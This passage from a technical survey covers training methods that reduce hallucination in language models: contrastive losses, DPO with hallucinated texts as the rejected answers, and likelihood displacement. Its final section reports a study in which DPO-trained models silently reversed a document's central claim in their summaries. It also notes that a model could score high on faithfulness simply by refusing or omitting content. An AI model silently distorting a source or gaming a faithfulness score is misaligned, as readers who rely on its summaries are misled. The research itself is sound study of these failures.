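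On CNN/DailyMail, the complete system reached 73.87 on QAGS, but its QuestEval score rose only from 30.68 to 30.73. On XSum, QuestEval improved clearly (15.57 to 16.86) and QAGS only slightly (13.19 to 13.48). ROUGE-L fell by 1.3 points on CNN/DailyMail and 3.2 on XSum. Without human judgments or a check for copying, it is uncertain how many errors the method removed.

### Text from graphs with unreliable references

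*Generating Faithful Text From a Knowledge Graph with Noisy Reference Text* (Hashem, Wang and colleagues, 2023) applied contrastive training to a harder case, in which the references themselves contain many hallucinations. One of its datasets pairs graphs of facts about houses in Melbourne with estate agents' advertisements, which include details missing from the graphs, such as views of the city skyline.

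The positives are the advertisement and a back-translated copy, and the negatives are advertisements for other houses that differ in all six main features, including the address and the number of bedrooms. Hashem and colleagues assume that an advertisement, however unreliable, fits its own house better than another one. They also mark each input to show how closely its reference follows the graph, and set the marker to the most faithful level when the model generates text.

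| Model | FactCC, houses | FactCC, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (JointGT) | 49.53 | 79.94 |
| Marker only | 52.97 | 81.98 |
| Contrastive loss only | 63.04 | 81.48 |
| Both | 63.61 | 82.85 |

On the house data, the contrastive loss accounts for almost all of the gain, while on the cleaner Wikipedia data the marker helped slightly more. FactCC is weak evidence, particularly because it is usually trained on news summaries, not property listings. In another test on 50 houses, ChatGPT also found fewer hallucinated facts in the full model's text than in the earlier systems' text.

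Contrasting a house's advertisement with those of other houses can teach the model to get the address and bedrooms right, but not to leave out an invented skyline view, because the view is part of the positive example. One of the full model's descriptions still claimed that a house was close to schools, shops and transport, and named an estate agent who had supposedly sold it.

### From invented errors to real ones

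In their study of span penalties, Huang and colleagues raise three objections to contrastive training on artificial negatives. The first is that references make poor positives, because human reviewers often prefer summaries written by large language models. This objection applies to CLIFF on XSum, where most references contain unsupported details and the loss draws the model's vectors towards those references.

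Their second objection is that artificial errors differ from the ones models make, which also vary by subject. This is convincing for entity swaps but less so for CLIFF's low-confidence outputs, which are real model summaries with uncertain labels. Their third objection is that labeling the whole text wastes information when only a few words are wrong. CO2Sum's decoder loss partly addresses this, but it requires the error's position, which is known only because a program inserted the error.

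Huang and colleagues therefore used real errors as negatives. GPT-4o marked 64% of Llama 3.2 1B's CNN/DailyMail summaries as unfaithful, 70% on XSum and 83% on SAMSum. For Llama 3.1 8B, the shares were 17%, 25% and 30%. Larger models still make errors that can serve as negatives, but a developer has to generate and check several summaries to find each one.

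## Preference training with hallucinated texts as the rejected answers

Contrastive training changes the probabilities of words only indirectly, by moving the vectors of good and bad summaries apart, while preference optimisation changes them directly. Developers of large language models mostly use it to make answers more helpful and less harmful, training on pairs of answers in which a person or another model preferred one. To reduce hallucination, they can use a faithful text as the chosen answer and a hallucinated text as the rejected one.

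### A loss that depends on a difference

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) compares the model in training with a frozen copy of itself, called the reference model. The copy is usually the model as it was after fine-tuning on example answers, and has nothing to do with a reference summary. For a prompt $x$, a chosen text $y^+$ and a rejected text $y^-$, Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, give a loss equivalent to

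$$\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{P_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{P_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Each log-ratio measures how far a text's probability has risen or fallen since preference training began, and $\beta$ sets how much that change counts. The table gives two worked examples with $\beta=0.1$.

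| | Log-ratio, chosen | Log-ratio, rejected | Difference × β | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Case A | +1 | −4 | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| Case B | −2 | −7 | 0.5 | 0.47 |

In case A, the good text has become 2.7 times as probable as before. In case B, its probability has fallen to about a seventh, but the loss is the same because the bad text's probability has fallen even more. A larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to the reference model. With $\beta$ at 0.5, the same difference of 5 would already reduce the loss to 0.08, leaving little reason to change the model further.

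Taking a difference, unlike penalising a whole false text, can target the false word without anyone having to mark it. Suppose the chosen text is "Anna Berg joined Norvik in 2019" and the rejected one ends in "2021". The words before the year have the same probabilities in both texts, so they cancel, and the loss depends only on the years. Words after the first difference don't cancel, even if they are identical, because their contexts differ.

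### When the chosen text loses probability

Case B is common in practice. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls it likelihood displacement and shows that it happens even with a single prompt and one-word answers. The researchers trained models to prefer one reply to a statement over another. When OLMo-1B learned to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at worst, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" became more likely. When the same model learned to prefer "Yes" to "No", "Yes" also lost probability, but much of it went to variants such as "yes", which is harmless.

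The cause is the last step, where the model multiplies its final vector by each token's row of numbers to get the scores. Suppose each row is a single number: 1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −1.5 for "Never". Training to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the final vector in the direction of the difference between their rows, −1 − (−1.5) = 0.5. A step of that size raises the score of "Yes" by 0.5 and lowers "No" by 0.5 and "Never" by 0.75. "No" rises relative to "Never", which lowers the loss, but "Yes" rises relative to both.

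For longer texts, Razin and colleagues find that the chosen text tends to lose more probability the more similar the model's vectors for the two texts are. They measure this with

$$\mathrm{CHES}=\langle H^+,H^-\rangle-\lVert H^+\rVert^2$$

where $H^+$ and $H^-$ are the sums of the model's internal vectors over the tokens of the chosen and rejected texts, and a higher score means greater similarity. *DPO-Shift* (2025) also names similarity as an important cause, and found that both texts lost probability on test data as well as in training. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) derives a different condition: a text gains probability if it wins comparisons more often than the model's current probabilities imply.

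This is a problem for hallucination training because a true summary and a copy with one name swapped are very similar texts. If the true summary becomes less probable, the lost probability may go to a faithful paraphrase or to a third summary with a different wrong name.

One remedy is to remove the pairs whose chosen and rejected texts are most similar, as measured by their CHES scores. When Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Filtering out the pairs with the highest CHES scores prevented the drop and worked better than adding the ordinary log loss on the chosen text, the other common remedy.

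### Translation with an added log loss

The added log loss was essential in a translation experiment. In *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization*, Tang, Chatterjee and Garg (2025) used ALMA-7B-R, a 7-billion-parameter translation model, to translate 27 million English news sentences. They found severe failures with an automatic detector that compares the meaning of source and translation, and used those translations as the rejected texts. For each one, the same model generated 40 new candidates, and a second tool selected the one closest in meaning to the source as the chosen text. This produced about 16,600 pairs.

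Apart from a weighting term, their loss is

$$\mathcal L=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{P_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{P_\theta(y^-\mid x)}\right)-\log P_\theta(y^+\mid x)$$

The loss uses no reference model, and its second term is the ordinary log loss. That term distinguishes case A from case B because it is 3 points lower in case A, where the chosen text gained probability. The table shows how many hallucinated translations the detector found among roughly half a million sentences per language.

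| Target language | Before training | Preference term only | Log loss only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 202 | 10 | 216 | 7 |
| German | 47 | 5 | 124 | 1 |
| Icelandic | 384 | 72 | 441 | 37 |
| Russian | 186 | 83,836 | 127 | 2 |
| Chinese | 2,178 | 174 | 931 | 73 |

With the preference term alone, the average hallucination rate rose from 0.127% to 3.556%, but almost all of the increase came from a collapse in Russian. In the other four languages, the preference term removed 81% to 95% of the hallucinations, far more than the log loss did. The rejected texts therefore accounted for most of the reduction, and the log loss prevented the collapse. Likelihood displacement is a plausible explanation for the collapse, although Tang and colleagues did not track the probabilities of the chosen texts.

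On separate test sentences, the combined loss reduced the hallucination rate from 0.127% to 0.005%. The rate also fell from 0.273% to 0.030% for French, Italian and Spanish, which the training pairs did not include. General translation quality fell by one point on a 100-point scale, but mixing in ordinary preference pairs reversed most of this decline.

Tang and colleagues used the same detector to select the training pairs and score the results, but a separate check for repeated phrases also showed an improvement. These hallucinations were severe, and 58% to 86% of them, depending on the language, consisted of repetition. The results are therefore weak evidence about subtler errors, such as a single wrong name. When they used a lower threshold that also counted milder mismatches, the reduction shrank from 96% to about 75%.

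### Errors injected into true summaries

*TrueBrief* (Lakara, Shi and Silavong, 2026) makes the rejected texts by adding errors to true summaries of news articles. A program finds the names and other entities in a summary, and a language model replaces them with false values. Llama-3.1-8B then paraphrases one or more sentences and adds details that the article doesn't support. The rejected text therefore contains both intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations, while the chosen text is the original summary.

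The experiments used Qwen2.5 models of four sizes, trained with $\beta=0.5$. GPT-4o split each generated summary into statements and checked them against the article. The table gives the share of statements that GPT-4o labelled as supported.

| Parameters | Before training | Fine-tuning on true summaries | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| 1.5 billion | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
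| 3 billion | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| 7 billion | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

Lakara and colleagues conclude that DPO substantially helps models below 3 billion parameters and that its advantage shrinks with size. The advantage over ordinary fine-tuning is 4 points for the smallest model, 2 for the next and none for the larger two. Even the largest gain is uncertain, because the smallest model's DPO score has a standard deviation of 0.04. A more detailed table in the paper also lists that model's score after ordinary fine-tuning as 0.75 instead of 0.73.

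The measure may also hide improvements in the larger models. When Lakara and colleagues tested it on summaries that people had found free of hallucination, the average score was 0.97. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.95 before any training, so its score had almost no room to rise. Another possible reason for the larger models' small measured gains is that they rarely make the injected kinds of error.

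The amount of injected error also seemed to matter. For the smallest model, swapping entities alone gave a score of 0.71, slightly below ordinary fine-tuning. Adding a few unsupported details raised the score to 0.77, but adding many brought it back to 0.71. Lakara and colleagues argue that heavily altered texts differ from the originals in style, so the model learns the style instead of the facts. The low score for swaps alone would fit the opposite problem, described by Razin and colleagues, in which the two texts are too similar. Both explanations are tentative because these differences in score are hardly larger than the variation between runs.

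Using several rejected texts for each true summary did not help. Three methods of doing this scored 0.73 or 0.74 on the smallest model, compared with 0.77 when using a single rejected text.

### Rejecting the model's own errors

An alternative is to let the model make a mistake and then correct it. *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues, 2026) applies this to instructions for patients leaving hospital. The model writes the instructions from a record of the hospital stay. A detector flags unsupported content, and the model revises those parts until the detector finds nothing more or the process reaches a set limit. The revision becomes the chosen text and the original becomes the rejected one. The best version used MedCAT, a tool that links medical terms in the record and the instructions to a database of concepts.

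Clinicians counted the hallucinations without knowing which system had written each text. Two clinicians checked each text from Llama-3.1-8B and resolved their disagreements.

| Llama-3.1-8B | Unsupported content | Contradicted facts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 21 | 8 | 29 |
| Fine-tuning on clinicians' texts | 50 | 7 | 57 |
| Revision with MedCAT at each use | 24 | 1 | 25 |
| DPO on revisions | 7 | 8 | 15 |

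DPO roughly halved the number of hallucinations, and the model no longer needed the detector after training. Fine-tuning on human-written instructions nearly doubled the number, probably because clinicians had included facts missing from the record the model received. GPT-5 produced 36 hallucinations when prompted without examples.

The reduction came entirely from unsupported content, and the number of contradicted facts did not change. This is odd, because revision at each use removed most of the contradictions and none of the unsupported content. The counts are small, but they suggest that the trained model did not simply learn to make the same corrections. It may have learned to mention fewer details that could be wrong.

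The benefit also varied between models. According to a single clinician, hallucinations fell from 26 to 13 for Llama-3.2-3B but only from 15 to 13 for Gemma-3-4B, which had fewer to begin with.

The model's own errors can be expected to work better than injected ones because DPO rewards a relative drop in the rejected text's probability. Cutting that probability from 0.4 to 0.04 lowers the loss exactly as much as cutting it from 0.001 to 0.0001, but the first change affects 36% of the model's answers and the second fewer than 0.1%. Much of the training on artificial errors that the model would never make is therefore wasted.

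The chosen text should also be one the model could plausibly write. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* (2025), a study of models that describe images, argues that DPO learns almost nothing from a chosen answer that the reference model finds very improbable. Its method uses GPT-4V to correct the model's own answers with as few changes as possible, then fine-tunes the model on the corrected answers before DPO. It also points out that training on pairs of answers from the same model can't remove an error that both answers contain.

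The results for text suggest the same. Severe translation errors fell by 96% in one study, and clinical hallucinations fell by 48% in another. These reductions are much larger than the one Lakara and colleagues achieved with their smallest model, where unsupported statements fell from 27% with ordinary fine-tuning to 23%. But the tasks, models and measures all differ, and none of these three studies trained the same model on both kinds of rejected text.

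### Omissions, refusals and wrong labels

The easiest way to correct an unsupported statement is to delete it. If this makes many chosen texts shorter or vaguer than the rejected ones, the model can lower the loss by writing less. Suppose a summary has ten statements, two of them unsupported. Deleting those two and four supported ones raises the share of supported statements from 80% to 100% but halves the useful content.

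Lakara and colleagues found that longer summaries scored lower for faithfulness, so they also had GPT-4o rate completeness on a five-point scale. The smallest model scored 2.66 for completeness after DPO and 2.54 after ordinary fine-tuning, so omission does not explain its gain in faithfulness. At 3 billion parameters, completeness was slightly lower with DPO, at 3.43 compared with 3.52, and faithfulness did not improve. In the clinical study, clinicians' ratings for relevance rose from 3.23 to 3.90 after DPO, which suggests that the texts had not become too vague to be useful, although a text can be rated relevant and still omit an important instruction.

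Refusals are an extreme form of omission. *Not All Needles Are Found* (2026) tested prompts that told models not to make things up, and notes that a model refusing every question would score 100% for faithfulness. ChatGPT-5-mini came close to this in some conditions, where it scored high for faithfulness but failed to find facts that were in the text. The experiment used prompts rather than training, but the same score would be just as misleading for a model trained on preference pairs.

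Detector errors have a more lasting effect in training than at the time of use. If the detector wrongly flags a true statement, it appears in the rejected text and the model learns to avoid it. If the detector misses a false statement, it can remain in the chosen text, making the model more likely to produce it. Seethakantha and colleagues list both kinds of error as a limitation of their method. In the translation study, native speakers confirmed severe errors in 97% of the flagged Chinese translations but only 87% of the German ones. Lowering the detector's threshold produced more pairs, with less certain labels, and the hallucination rate after training was 0.018% instead of 0.005%.

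### Open questions and ordinary preference data

Most preference data has no faithfulness labels. In an example from Chaduvula and colleagues, an annotator judging answers to a question about the capital of Australia may prefer a confident answer about Sydney to the single word "Canberra". Training on that preference with DPO makes the false answer more probable.

F-DPO has GPT-4o-mini label every answer in a set of preference pairs as factual or hallucinated. If the chosen answer is hallucinated and the rejected one is factual, F-DPO swaps them. A language model also writes false versions of factual answers to create more pairs with one factual and one hallucinated answer. For such pairs, F-DPO subtracts a constant $\lambda$, set to 100, from the difference between the log-ratios. With $\beta=0.1$, this subtracts 10 from the scaled difference, so the model keeps learning from a pair long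 after ordinary DPO would have nearly stopped. But the loss still depends only on the difference, so the factual answer can still lose probability.

The table gives the share of answers to open-ended prompts that GPT-4o-mini scored below 5 out of 10 for factuality.

| Model | Before | Ordinary DPO | F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 8.4% |
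| Qwen2-7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 8.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 15.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.2% | 40.0% | 30.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | 11.6% |

Ordinary DPO increased hallucination in five of the seven models. F-DPO did better than ordinary DPO on all seven, but the smaller Gemma model still hallucinated more than before training. GPT-4o-mini both labelled the data and graded the answers, so the size of the gains is uncertain. On TruthfulQA, which has its own answer key, Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy in picking the one correct answer rose from 50.0% to 58.5%, which supports a real but smaller improvement.

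### Faithfulness lost during alignment

General preference training can also make a model less faithful to a text it is given. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) wrote 940 pairs of documents that differ only in their central claim. One version makes a claim that models tend to treat as true, and the other makes a conflicting claim. Each model summarised both, and a language model judged whether each summary reported the claim as written. A summary with a separate, clearly marked disclaimer also counted as faithful.

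The main measure is the faithfulness rate on the first version minus the rate on the second, in percentage points. Published checkpoints are available from each training stage for two families of open models, Tulu 3 and OLMo 3. The final stage is reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check.

| Model | After fine-tuning | After DPO | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | 6.3 | 26.1 | 23.2 |
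| Tulu 3 70B | 4.2 | 31.2 | 31.4 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 5.0 | 11.3 | 11.6 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 12.3 | 24.7 | 21.0 |

Faithfulness changed most on safety-related texts, such as health misinformation and claims about social groups. When these texts conflicted with its beliefs, Tulu 3 70B reported the claim faithfully in 90.9% of cases before DPO and 36.3% after. In 46.9% of cases, the DPO-trained model reported the opposite of the document's claim without telling the reader. On subjective topics, where models have no firm belief, faithfulness stayed at about 94%.

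Zahraei and colleagues distinguish this from hallucination because the model changes existing content instead of inventing new content. Under Ji and colleagues' definitions, however, a summary that reverses its source is an intrinsic hallucination. The form of the error depends on the text. In direct summaries of 328 real health-misinformation posts from Reddit, seven models were unfaithful 37% to 46% of the time, but they usually weakened the claim and almost never reversed it.

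Zahraei and colleagues suggest that faithful summaries of harmful claims appear as rejected answers in the preference data, and that the model generalises from these. The evidence is mixed. When they repeated the training of an 8-billion-parameter model without the safety data, the gap on safety texts after DPO fell only from 40.4 to 32.9 points. Most of the gap must therefore have another source, unless the filter missed much of the relevant data. They also acknowledge that they have not separated the effect of DPO from that of the preferences it learns from, so another method could produce the same result with the same data.

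Zahraei and colleagues then replaced the preference data. They ran DPO on the fine-tuned Tulu 3 8B with 1,119 pairs in which the chosen text was a faithful summary of a conflicting document. The overall gap was 10.7 points, compared with 21.6 for the published DPO model. Faithfulness on conflicting safety texts was 85.0%, compared with 55.2% for the published model. But the fine-tuned model scored 86.0% before any DPO, so the new pairs avoided the published model's drop in faithfulness without improving on the fine-tuned model. Leaving out the general preference data may have been enough to avoid that drop. Zahraei and colleagues did not test whether the retrained model was still as safe or capable.

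The order of training matters to developers because general preference training after a faithfulness stage could undo part of its benefit. Ordinary summarisation tests may not reveal the loss, because their source texts rarely conflict with what the model has learned. Developers also need to check the preference data for pairs that reject a summary only because its source makes an objectionable claim. In such cases, the chosen text could report the claim accurately and add a separate disclaimer. Gemma 3 12B often did this with texts about social groups. When Zahraei and colleagues instructed it not to add opinions, the disclaimers disappeared and its faithfulness fell from 86.9% to 60.6%.
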